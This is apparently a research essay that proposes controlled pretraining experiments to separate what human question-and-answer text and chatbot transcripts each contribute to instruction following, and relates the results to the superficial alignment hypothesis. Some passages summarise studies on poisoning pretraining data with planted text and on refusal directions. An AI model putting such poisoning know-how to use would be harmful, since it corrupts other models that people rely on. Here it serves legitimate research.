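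Researchers often remove one kind of text and then a second as well, which leaves one combination untested. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) did this to find out how PaLM, a Google model, had learned to translate from ordinary web text. It trained small versions of PaLM without the translations in the corpus (0.5% of the training examples), then also without other text that mixes two languages (1%). On translation from widely used languages into English, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 12.5 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) with the full corpus, 5.1 without translations and 3.9 without either kind of text. The paper didn't train a model with the translations but without the other mixed-language text, so the experiment can't show whether translations alone would have been enough.

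### Starting from old text

A team could get a corpus without transcripts by filtering a recent web crawl or by using an old one. Filtering requires recognizing transcripts, which are rarely labeled. Relying on the crawl date is much more reliable. Yan and colleagues point out that a page can be crawled many years after someone wrote it, but that gap doesn't matter here, because a page crawled in 2021 can't contain a reply from ChatGPT.

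Even if a corpus contains only early pages, a later model may have influenced which pages were selected. The corpus behind DatedGPT uses a filter that Wettig and colleagues describe as a small model trained on Llama 3 70B's ratings of educational value. So a chatbot-era model influenced which pages from 2013 the first DatedGPT model was trained on. C4, a corpus from the April 2019 crawl, avoids this problem because its developers selected pages with simple hand-written rules.

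Another advantage of C4 is that models for one of the four cells already exist. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on C4 and 24 other corpora to study how well small experiments predict larger ones. Their largest models have 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and they trained each of these three times from different random starting points. They released all the models and corpora. A team that copied their setup could use the C4 models for the cell with human question-and-answer text and no transcripts, and would only have to train models for the other three cells.

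The same collection would allow a pilot study without any new training, because it includes models trained on Dolma 1.7, on Dolma 1.7 without Reddit, and on Dolma 1.7 without FLAN, the collection of templated instructions. Magnusson and colleagues tested these models on multiple-choice questions, but the pilot could give them bare requests. One limit is that FLAN has the form of instructions but not a chatbot's register. The pilot also couldn't measure an interaction between Reddit and FLAN, because no model in the collection lacks both. The Reddit result would depend on whether the corpus kept replies next to the posts they answer.

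### Replacing the removed text

Removing text from the training data always changes something else. If a team deletes forum threads without replacing them, the model trains on fewer tokens. If the team replaces them with random web pages, the model may learn much less about programming, because forum answers contain a lot of technical knowledge. If the model then fails to explain a Python error, the cause could be that it doesn't know how to answer questions or that it doesn't know Python.

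Earlier experiments handled this only partly. Tice and colleagues used random repeats as replacements, which kept the token count the same but not the mix of topics. The PaLM experiment replaced the translations with mixed-language text, so the model that lost one source got more of the other.

Wettig and colleagues' labels would allow a closer match because they give every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Topic and format are nearly independent, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means complete independence, so most topics appear in most formats. An experimenter who removes a forum thread about car repairs can therefore replace it with an article of similar length about cars.

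The topics are broad, though. "Software development" covers web design as well as compilers, and a thread about one obscure error message may have no counterpart in ordinary prose. The team should also test the finished models on factual knowledge, using cloze questions that don't require the model to answer a request. If the four models score about equally, the replacement worked. If they don't, the team can compare them only on requests about facts that all four got right.

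The replacement pages should also be of similar quality, but the filter behind DCLM-Baseline would be a poor way to choose them, because it would bring back some of the chatbot style that the experiment is meant to control. It would be safer to choose them by length, spelling and how predictable the text is to a small model trained only on old pages.

For a run of 100 billion tokens, the plan could look like this:

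| Model | 94 billion tokens | 5 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source | common text | matched prose | matched prose |
| Human text only | common text | human questions and answers | matched prose |
| Transcripts only | common text | matched prose | transcripts |
| Both sources | common text | human questions and answers | transcripts |

The common text should come in the same order in all four, so that as little as possible differs between them.

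### Varying the dose and the timing

One billion tokens of transcripts is 1% of the corpus, close to the share of chat data in Olmo 3's midtraining. It is also about a hundred times the rough estimate for transcripts scraped into Dolma. An experiment with only this amount could show that transcripts can teach instruction following, but not that the amount on the open web does. Extra models trained with 10 million and 100 million tokens of transcripts would cover the range down to the Dolma estimate. At roughly 800 tokens per conversation, the three amounts are about 12,500, 125,000 and 1.25 million conversations.

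These extra models should be trained without human question-and-answer text. If either source is enough alone, as in the first invented example, no dose would appear to help in a corpus that still contained that text.

Research on deliberately planted text suggests that the dose will matter more before instruction tuning than after it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) slanted models towards particular answers with planted text that made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. Larger doses shifted the base models more, but the differences between doses narrowed after instruction tuning.

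Testing the effect of timing requires a separate model, because text at the end of training can have an outsized effect, as it did for Tice and colleagues. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training text, shows how to test stages of training separately. One of its models had a weak filter during the main pretraining and a strong one in the final stage. This experiment could add one model that gets all of its billion tokens of transcripts in the last tenth of training.

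### Separating form from provenance

Suppose the billion tokens of transcripts turn out to have a large effect. Their authorship, form or register could be responsible, and other text in the same slot can help pull these apart:

| Text in the slot | Who wrote the answers | Request and reply? | Chatbot register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | chatbot | yes | yes |
| Transcripts with the answers shuffled | chatbot | yes, but the answers don't fit | yes |
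| Chatbot answers without the requests | chatbot | no | yes |
| Forum threads with chat labels | people | yes | no |
| Matched prose | people | no | no |

The shuffled version keeps every word of the transcripts but pairs each request with the answer to a different request. If training on it works as well as training on the real transcripts, the model needed to learn only that answers follow requests, and could already produce answers that fit. If it works much worse, matching each request with its own answer matters too.

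For the third row, a program can turn transcripts into prose by deleting the user's turns and the labels, leaving only the answers, as if they were articles. It should also drop answers that begin by restating the question, as about a tenth of LIMA's did, because these still contain a kind of request. Asking a chatbot to rewrite the answers as essays would produce smoother text but change the content as well as the form.

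In the fourth row, people wrote everything except the labels. Patel and colleagues put "Instruction:" and "Answer:" before the two parts of each training pair, and a script could add the same labels to a forum question and its best reply. The script shouldn't fix the spelling or make the reply friendlier, and no language model should edit the text.

Comparing labeled forum threads with transcripts still mixes authorship with register, since people and chatbots write differently. Choosing human answers that already read like an assistant's could narrow the gap, using automatic filters like those Zhou and colleagues applied to Stack Exchange. A billion tokens of such answers may be hard to find, so this comparison might have to use fewer tokens.

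The two sources may be impossible to separate beyond that point. If a human answer and a chatbot's answer had the same content, form and style, they would be the same text, and a model would learn the same thing from either. Provenance matters in an experiment as a practical guide to where certain kinds of text come from.

### Testing the finished models

Every model should face the same requests in three conditions: unprompted, with examples in the prompt, and after light tuning.

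The layout of the unprompted test must not itself cue the model to follow instructions. Šekrst found that chat markers alone changed a tuned model's behavior more than any rewording of the question. A model trained on forum threads labeled "Instruction:" and "Answer:" would also have an advantage if the test used those labels. It would be best to test once with no labels and once with a pair of labels that appears in none of the training texts. For the second condition, the examples should be plain answers written by people, because examples like URIAL's would show every model a chatbot's register.

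A thousand human-written examples would be enough for the third condition. All models should train on the same examples in the same order, for a number of passes fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues instead chose their version of LIMA by hand, from between the 5th and 10th passes. In this experiment, choosing by hand could lead researchers to favor one model without meaning to.

The choice of tuning data can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tuned one small mathematical model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on a maths test varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. In this experiment, tuning on polished articles might favour the model trained on transcripts, and tuning on blunt forum replies might favour the one trained on forums. The team should use at least two quite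 different human-written tuning sets and report the results for each.

Wang and Heckel use almost no tuning data. Their method gives the model one labeled example, then trains it on the test questions by rewarding whichever answer it gives most often. Choosing a different example changed the results by less than 1%. The method only works when answers are easy to compare, as in maths. If a model writes 20 different letters of complaint, there is no most common answer to reward.

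Small models create another difficulty, because even untuned ones pass some IFEval prompts by luck. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that accuracy at small scale is often noisy or no better than chance. It also warns against using prediction error on general text instead, which is a poor guide to task performance. Magnusson and colleagues had more success with the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Using such measures on models that took just 0.01% of the target's computation, they correctly predicted more than 80% of the time which corpus would do better on several benchmarks.

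For instruction following, two measures of this kind would be useful:

fit = log p(answer | request) − log p(answer to another request | request)

reply = log p(answer | request) − log p(more requests | request)

Each log-probability should be averaged per token so that longer answers aren't penalized for their length. The first measure tests whether the model can match an answer to its request. The second tests whether the model is more likely to answer a request than to list more requests, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing. Training on transcripts might greatly raise the second measure but barely change the first. The test answers should include both blunt human replies and chatbot-style ones, because a model trained on transcripts will assign a higher probability to the chatbot's wording.

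These measures can't replace real responses. People should also read a sample of them and judge whether each one attempts the task, because judge models tend to prefer a chatbot's style.

### What a filter leaves behind

A team can be certain that a corpus from 2019 contains no ChatGPT transcripts. It can't be nearly as certain about human questions and answers, which have to be found page by page. Suppose they make up 5% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and a classifier finds 95% of them. The amount left is

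100 billion × 0.05 × (1 − 0.95) = 250 million tokens

LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens, so the leftover text is about 333 times as large. A classifier that found 99.9% would still miss 5 million tokens, nearly seven times as many as LIMA contains. It would have to find more than 99.98% to leave less text than LIMA contains. Wettig and colleagues' format classifier agrees with the large model it was trained to imitate about 92% of the time.

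The comparison with LIMA somewhat overstates the power of the leftovers. LIMA's examples came all at once, after pretraining, and the model saw each of them several times. The leftovers would be scattered through all of training, at 0.25% of the text, and the model would forget some of what it learned from them. They are also ordinary forum threads, with jokes and useless replies. But nobody knows how much scattered human dialogue a model needs, so the team can't assume that 250 million tokens are too few.

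Research on languages has run into the same problem. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) asked why models trained on English did surprisingly well in other languages. They found that up to 1% of the text in the supposedly English corpora was non-English, which is within the error rate of a good language classifier. In a large corpus, 1% is hundreds of millions of tokens, and models did better in the languages they had seen more of.

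Filters that remove whole pages can miss short passages in the pages they keep. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases in English documents. They tried to stop models from learning medicine, and compared removing whole documents with ignoring individual tokens. To ignore a token, they set its weight in the training loss to zero, as instruction tuning does with the request. With token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With whole-document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computation.

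The same approach could catch an FAQ at the bottom of a product page or an interview in the middle of an article. The classifier would have to mark whole exchanges, though, because a medical term is recognizable by itself, while whether a sentence is a reply depends on what comes before it. If only the replies were deleted, the model would see many requests followed by something else and might learn not to answer.

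Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still work if researchers lower its threshold, so that it removes more of the other text along with the target. A low threshold suits this experiment because researchers can easily replace wrongly removed text, such as essays with rhetorical questions, with matched prose.

The team should measure what the filter missed, however good the filter is. For example, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) checked 5,000 lines from each of its training corpora and concluded that its 1,000-megabyte corpora contained at most about 1 megabyte of stray English. That was less than the 5 megabytes used to train the smallest models in which it measured any alignment between languages, so the stray English was unlikely to explain the results.

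Checking 5,000 passages would not be enough for this experiment. If reviewers find no question-and-answer exchanges in n random passages, they can be 95% confident that the true share of passages containing them is below about 3/n. For 5,000 passages, that limit is 0.06%, or 60 million tokens out of 100 billion. To show that the remaining exchanges amount to less text than LIMA, reviewers would need to check about 400,000 passages and find none.

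Varying the amount of human dialogue as well, with models trained on 0.25%, 1% and 5%, would be more practical. If the score rises steadily with the amount, the team can use the 0.25% result to estimate roughly how much the leftover human dialogue contributes. If 0.25% does as well as 5%, very little human dialogue is enough, but the team still doesn't know what happens with none. In that case the supposed effect of human dialogue, Y₁₀ − Y₀₀, would be close to zero even if human dialogue had taught the model all of its instruction following.

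### Cost and the role of chance

Yan and colleagues report that pretraining one DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Four models with three runs each would therefore take

4 × 3 × 2,000 = 24,000 GPU-hours

Six more versions would cover the most useful additions: the two smaller doses of transcripts, the late dose, the shuffled transcripts, the answers without requests and the labeled forum threads. With three runs each, they would add 36,000 hours and bring the total to 60,000. Varying the human text would take more hours still. The tuning and testing would add little, because a thousand examples contain far less text than 100 billion tokens.

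The repeated runs are necessary because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs of their largest models was as high as 2 points on most tasks for some corpora. If σ is this standard deviation and n is the number of runs per cell, the standard error of the interaction is

2σ / √n = 2 × 2 / √3 ≈ 2.3 points

Three runs would be plenty to detect the invented interaction of −48 points, but an interaction of 3 or 4 points could easily be noise. The standard error of a single source's effect is smaller, about 1.6 points. These error estimates come from multiple-choice tests, and scores for open-ended requests may vary more.

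A pilot could use less compute. Each of the larger models that Wettig and colleagues trained took 183 hours on the faster H100 chips, so twelve such runs would take about 2,200 hours.

Some of the budget should also go to testing different learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared versions of a corpus using a small GPT-2 model at two similar learning rates, and switching between them reversed which version looked better. If all four models share one learning rate, it may happen to suit one of them. Repeating the pilot at two or three learning rates would show whether the result depends on this setting.

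### Running many experiments in one model

Running several experiments within a single training run could greatly reduce such costs. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments this way. They retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and changed 3.7 billion of them (1.8%). In one experiment, they added texts about invented people and places to see how many times a fact must appear before a model learns it. In another, they replaced 0.09% of the text with synthetic maths problems, which clearly improved the model's results on problems of that kind.

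Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five gave similar results. The changes also had little effect on the model as a whole. It answered 55.15% of a set of unrelated benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the original model.

The method depends on the experiments being independent. If Yᵢ is the outcome of experiment i, and T is any set of the other experiments, then

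Yᵢ with experiment i alone = Yᵢ with experiment i and T

where the equals sign means that the outcomes have the same probability distribution. Bordt and Pawelczyk test this before the main run. They take a partly trained model, continue its training briefly with about 1% of the text coming from one experiment, and measure the outcomes of all ten. They then repeat this for each of the others. They found no sign that their experiments affected each other. Benchmarks did, as one would expect: training on the answers to an easy science test raised the score on a harder one by 6.2 points.

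This method is poorly suited to separating the two sources of instruction following. One model can be used to test both invented facts about one town and synthetic maths problems, because they affect different outcomes. Forum threads and transcripts would both affect whether the model does what people ask, so a model trained on both would get a single score that can't be divided between them. The method also requires that experiments don't interact, but the interaction between these two sources is one of the things the experiment is supposed to measure.

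Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviors, and warn that changing a large part of the training text may alter the model's overall behavior. Removing human question-and-answer text would change 5% of the corpus, nearly three times as much as all ten of their experiments combined.

The method could still answer narrower questions, such as how many examples a model needs to learn a new format. A team could invent ten pairs of labels for requests and replies, use each pair a different number of times in one corpus, and then test how well the model responds to each. The formats could influence each other, since a model that has learned nine may learn the tenth more quickly, but the independence test could check for that.

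The test could also preview the main experiment with little compute. A team could take four copies of a partly trained C4 model and briefly continue training them with extra forum threads, transcripts, both or neither. This would show which source adds more to a model already trained on some human dialogue, but not what a model could learn without any.

### From small models to large ones

An experiment with 1.3-billion-parameter models is affordable, but the models people use are far larger. There is reasonable evidence that tests on small models can at least show which of two corpora is better for larger ones. In Magnusson and colleagues' tests, results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which corpus would do better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also argues that training data affects small and large models in consistent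 ways.

Predicting which source will win is easier than predicting by how much, and the size of an effect can change a lot with scale. In the PaLM experiment, removing translations lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score on translation into English from widely used languages by 7.4 points, but the 8-billion-parameter model's score by only 1.8. The larger model still scored 17.3 after the filters removed all the text they recognized as foreign, perhaps because it made better use of what they had missed.

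Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where filtering hurt larger models more, possibly because they gave larger models more text, while both PaLM models trained on the same number of examples. The kind of ability may also matter. Medicine consists of many separate facts, which can't all come from the few pages that filtering misses. Replying to requests may be closer to a single habit that a capable model can learn from a few examples.

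If so, leftover dialogue becomes a bigger problem as models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned a narrow planted behavior from nearly the same number of examples, although the larger models trained on far more ordinary text. Instruction following is much broader than that behavior, so the comparison is loose. A filter that misses a fixed share of human dialogue will also leave more of it in a larger corpus. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the same 0.25% of that would be 37.5 billion tokens.

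Instruction tuning can also shrink the differences. In the study of slanted answers, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, while those with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. A gap between two small tuned models might therefore disappear at larger sizes, even if the larger base models still differed.

A large effect in small models would not prove that large models need the same source. A small model trained without forum text may fail to answer requests because it is bad at learning from the few exchanges that the filter missed. It would help to run the four cells at several sizes, say 150 million, 500 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with the same number of tokens per parameter. The smaller sizes add little compute. Effects that stay steady or grow with model size are more likely to hold at larger scale.

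The team could then use its remaining budget to train the most informative cells at about 7 billion parameters. With the same number of tokens per parameter, each run would need about 29 times as much computation as a DatedGPT model, or 58,000 A100-hours. Training all four cells once would take 232,000 A100-hours, nearly ten times as many as the whole original experiment. If the budget allowed only one large model, it should be the one with neither source, because developers have already trained many models with human dialogue but nobody has reported training a large one without it.

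## What would each result mean for the superficial alignment hypothesis?

If a model trained without chatbot transcripts becomes a good assistant after a little tuning, that supports the superficial alignment hypothesis in its most interesting form, as a claim about what human writing can teach. If only models trained on transcripts become good assistants this way, the hypothesis may still be true as Zhou and colleagues worded it, but it explains much less, because pretraining already included something like instruction tuning. A measure published in 2026 could express the difference in bits.

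### Little data, few parameters or just a prompt

Zhou and colleagues wrote that tuning mainly teaches a model which style to use, but they did not explain how to tell style from ability. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an early online critique, calls the wording vague and focuses on a testable consequence, that a rather small set of examples should be enough for tuning. Other researchers argue instead that tuning needs to change only a few of a model's parameters, or that a good prompt can replace tuning.

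A small change in parameters is weak evidence that a model already had an ability, because even a small adapter could hold a lot of new information. An adapter is a set of extra weights that developers train without changing the model's own weights, and it often has less than 1% as many parameters as the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 1% stored at 16 bits each is 140 megabytes, nearly fifty times the size of LIMA's examples, which come to about 3 megabytes of plain text. Prompting is better evidence because it doesn't change the weights, although a prompt can also add information, as URIAL's ChatGPT-style answers did.

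*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses a narrower test, which counts as superficial only what a model gains when researchers retrain its output layer, the last step, which turns its internal state into word probabilities. Maths reasoning does not count as superficial under this test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to that form, and they got higher maths scores with less added information by using other methods.

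### Task complexity

Their own definition puts all these claims on one scale. Let T be a task, made up of inputs (such as requests) and a rule for scoring outputs. Let θ be a model's weights. The complexity of reaching score δ with that model is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : P, given θ, scores at least δ on T }

where P is a computer program and its length is in bits. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would need a very long program on their own need only a short one with a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cutoff for "short" or for a good score, so they report a curve of the best score at each length.

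Nobody can compute the true minimum. Researchers can only find programs that work and measure them, which gives an upper limit. Each program here is a Python script plus whatever it needs to adapt the model, which may be a prompt, some training examples or an adapter. Standard software libraries don't count. The program stores text in compressed form, using the model's own predictions, so a text costs about

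−Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) bits

Text that the model already finds likely is therefore cheap to include.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues used IFEval to test instruction following. They made 37,000 training examples by having a tuned Olmo 3 model answer similar requests and keeping the answers that passed. They then adapted the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, taken after the first stage of pretraining. Its best score was 68.5%, with a program of about 2.5 × 10⁷ bits, or 3 megabytes. The best score starting from random weights was 26.6%, which is high for a floor, presumably because a model can pass some prompts by luck.

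On school maths, much shorter programs raised scores substantially. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored below 30% without help and 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, more than half of which was the script.

The tuned models needed hardly any further adaptation, and programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (just over a kilobyte) made almost no difference to their scores. They also scored higher. The best IFEval score for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, rose from 49.6% after pretraining to 70.5% after tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and that later training shortens the program needed to reach them.

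Two details complicate that conclusion. The developers of both models included training data for these tests in the later stages, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop in program length. Their pretrained Olmo 3 also comes from before midtraining, so some of the drop may be due to the instruction data its developers added during midtraining.

Even that early checkpoint is not a clean model, because its web data includes pages from after ChatGPT's release.

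### How many bits transcripts are worth

Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not compare models with and without transcripts. The extension that follows is our own suggestion, and we know of no study that has tried it. Take two base models whose training differs only in whether it included transcripts, and compute

saving(δ) = C(T_δ | clean model) − C(T_δ | contaminated model)

If the clean model needs 2 million bits to reach a given score and the contaminated one needs 0.5 million, the transcripts saved 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes.

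The clean model alone gives an upper limit on how much transcripts can save. They can't save more than the whole program that the clean model needs, because a program can't have negative length. If a clean model reaches a good score with LIMA's 1,000 examples, then even a billion tokens of transcripts can save at most the 1,000 examples needed to reach that score.

The saving will probably vary with the score. With no prompt, the program is little more than the script. A short prompt adds perhaps a few thousand bits, and the LIMA dataset would add about 2 million if the model needed 3 bits to encode each token. The two curves relating score to program length could start far apart and meet well before 2 million bits, so a single figure for the saving would hide how much it varies.

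Compression also poses a problem. Suppose the contaminated model can encode LIMA at only 2.5 bits per token because the answers sound like a chatbot's. Its encoding of LIMA would then be 375,000 bits shorter than the clean model's, even if both models needed all 1,000 examples. This reduction is real, but it comes from familiarity with the chatbot register. Compressing the examples for both models with the same third model would remove it, and any remaining reduction would mean that the contaminated model needed fewer or simpler examples.

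Transcripts would appear to supply more if models were scored with AlpacaEval instead of IFEval, because AlpacaEval's judge rewards the style that transcripts teach. Both program lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible lengths, so the difference between them could be too high or too low. Researchers should search equally hard for short programs for each model.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure that needs no such search. It adds up how much worse the model predicts each tuning answer, just before training on it, than the finished model predicts new ones:

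excess = Σᵢ (loss on answer i before training on it − final loss on test answers)

The total estimates how much general information the model took from the tuning data. Donoway and colleagues use toy examples to show that learning a format produces a brief early burst, unlike learning a new ability. When a clean model and a contaminated one are tuned on the same examples in the same order, the clean model should catch up quickly if transcripts supply only format, but the gap should last if they supply more. Researchers would also have to report the final loss, because a model that learns nothing gets as low a total as one that already knew everything.

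### What the possible results would mean

The table covers the four models in the proposed experiment and, unless otherwise noted, assumes light tuning on about a thousand human-written examples.

| Result | What the models do | What gains | What loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text suffices | Only the two models with human question-and-answer text become good assistants | The claim that little data is enough, and that human writing can prepare a model for it | The idea that chatbot text explains easy tuning |
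| Only transcripts suffice | Only the two models with transcripts do | The claim that little data is enough, but only for contaminated models | The claim that human writing is enough |
| Either suffices | All but the model with neither source do | The claim that little data is enough, whichever source a model had | The claim that any broad pretraining would do |
| Neither is needed | All four do | The claim that little data is enough, in its broadest form | The idea that models must learn from visible requests and replies before tuning |
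| Models differ unprompted but converge after equal tuning | Transcripts or human dialogue raise the rate of unprompted replies, but tuned scores match | The claim that tuning mostly selects a kind of text the model can already write | The use of unprompted behavior as a measure of ability |

These results test the claim about few parameters only if the team also tunes each model with a small adapter. The claim about prompting needs a separate comparison, with three plain examples in each model's prompt. If the examples are enough to make the models perform equally well, that supports the claim. If the models perform equally well only after tuning, that weakens the claim about prompting but not the claim about little data.

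A finding that only transcripts suffice would be hard to reconcile with LIMA, because its base model, LLaMA 1, predates ChatGPT. The most likely explanation would be model size, since a model with 1.3 billion parameters might need transcripts while one with 65 billion can learn enough from forums.

A finding that neither source is needed would be ambiguous evidence for the hypothesis, because it has more than one explanation. Ordinary prose may already have taught the model how replies relate to requests, or the relation may be so easy to learn that a thousand examples taught it from scratch. Both count as short programs, but only the first fits the idea that tuning brings out an existing ability. Tuning on answers alone would help to distinguish the two. Hewitt and colleagues expected this to produce a nonsense model when they first tried it, but it didn't. Even with that test, dialogue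 or assistant text that the filter missed could still explain the result.

If the gap closes after a thousand examples, the models were nearly equal in what they could do before tuning. The evidence for this weakens as more tuning is needed, and it would be much weaker if the gap closed only after tuning as heavy as DatedGPT's.

### Does it matter who wrote the pretraining text?

One view is that a contaminated base model can't support the hypothesis, however little tuning it needs, because it has had instruction tuning under another name. The mathematics supports this view. For a transcript with a request r and a reply a, the pretraining loss is

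−log p(r, a) = −log p(r) − log p(a | r)

The last term is exactly what instruction tuning minimizes. Pretraining on transcripts therefore includes instruction tuning and adds practice at predicting requests.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths questions to several base models with no labels or examples, and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each response was an attempt to answer. Every response from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models was. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths tests when given only the question, but 23.8% when also given four worked examples, which normally help a base model. Its developers had included question-and-answer data from a chat model in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect the developers joined each question to its answer as continuous text. They describe such models as already similar to tuned ones.

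DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of the models tested, and the paper describes it as nearly a pure base model. It came out two years after ChatGPT, so its web data probably included some ChatGPT transcripts. If so, those transcripts alone were not enough to make it answer reliably. Qwen may answer reliably because of data that its developers added deliberately. But the two models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, so something else could explain the gap.

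The opposing view is that the hypothesis concerns when a model learns, so it doesn't matter who wrote the text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition supports this reading, since it refers only to the model's weights. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* had a similar argument. One argued that a model trained partly on instruction data still learns to predict the next word on the internet. Another agreed that the model learns to predict the next word, but did not accept "on the internet".

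This second view is the right one for a developer. Someone who wants an assistant soon needs to know how much tuning a particular model requires, and a contaminated model that needs little tuning is useful wherever its ability came from.

As an explanation, though, the superficial alignment hypothesis would also apply to cases where it is clearly wrong. If a finished chatbot were relabelled a base model, Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results imply that it would need about a kilobyte of adaptation, but nobody would conclude that instruction tuning had taught it nothing. Moving the same examples from tuning into pretraining makes tuning look just as superficial, without changing what the model had to learn or which text it learned from.

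The line between pretraining and post-training is also partly a matter of preference. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter essay, counts midtraining as part of post-training, while Chan and colleagues count it as pretraining. Olmo 3's billion tokens of Tülu 3 conversations therefore count against the hypothesis under the first definition and for it under the second. Reporting what text a model was trained on, how much of it, and when would avoid the problem.

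Contamination can also mislead researchers about how tuning works. *Base LLMs refuse too* looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing this direction from the base model almost stopped it refusing, as it does in tuned models. Tuning seemed to strengthen a mechanism that was already there. In LLaMA 1, the only one of the three that predates ChatGPT, the same intervention failed on the base model but worked on the tuned one, so tuning may have built something new. Testing only the two newer models would have made the hypothesis look better supported than it is. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could account for the difference.

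Maths research gives a more extreme reason for caution. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its score on MATH-500, a maths test, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had the ability. One explanation is that it had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The review treats the cause as unsettled, since the training method itself may amplify behaviors the model already has.

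A small amount of late training can change the outcome. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B at the end of its main pretraining with the same model after another 5 billion tokens, an increase of about 0.1%. Both received the same responses and the same random rewards, but the results differed.

If light tuning works on a model whose pretraining data included AI-generated assistant text, the result shows that the model already had the ability to follow instructions. Only a model pretrained without such text can show that the ability came from human writing. Dismissing the superficial alignment hypothesis altogether would still go too far, because LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 also responded well to light tuning.

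### The objection that tuning teaches more than style

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, attack the claim about little data directly. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples, from 100 up to as many as 10,000 or so, and found that scores roughly followed

P = a · D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples, and a and b depend on the model and the task. For Llama 3 8B, their estimates of b imply that ten times as many examples multiply the maths score by 1.35. On IFEval the factor is 1.21 with Conifer, a dataset full of detailed constraints, and 1.12 with the human-written Dolly, whose requests rarely contain any.

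A curve like this never levels off, so no small set of examples can provide all the improvement available from more data. But the curve is based on only a few dataset sizes and would eventually predict scores above 100%.

Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. Learning style alone did not help much with maths. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of school maths problems after tuning on LIMA and 46.5% after tuning on 1,000 maths examples. GPT-4o, acting as judge, nonetheless preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time. Judges' preferences are therefore somewhat suspect as evidence for the hypothesis.

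Another experiment fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its cutoff. The base model then correctly answered 37% of questions that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed singer. A version first tuned on multi-step questions about older facts answered 55%. That earlier tuning made the model better at using new knowledge, which is hard to describe as a change of style.

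Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the objection requires the best possible score, which may take unlimited information to reach on some tasks. Their definition measures only how long a program must be to reach a given score. A 151-kilobyte program brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on the same kind of maths problem, and much longer programs barely improved on that. This reply defends the claim that a short program is enough for a good score, but not the claim that tuning teaches only style.

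The Interconnects essay gives up the second claim, calling the hypothesis wrong if it means that tuning only changes style. It still holds that tuning mostly draws out behavior already in the base model, and that most of the gain comes early. Its best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked examples.

Later papers disagree about that evidence. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that later training cannot bring out an ability the model did not gain in pretraining. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found a counterexample in a controlled setting, where frequent, accurate rewards taught behaviors that the base model almost never produced.

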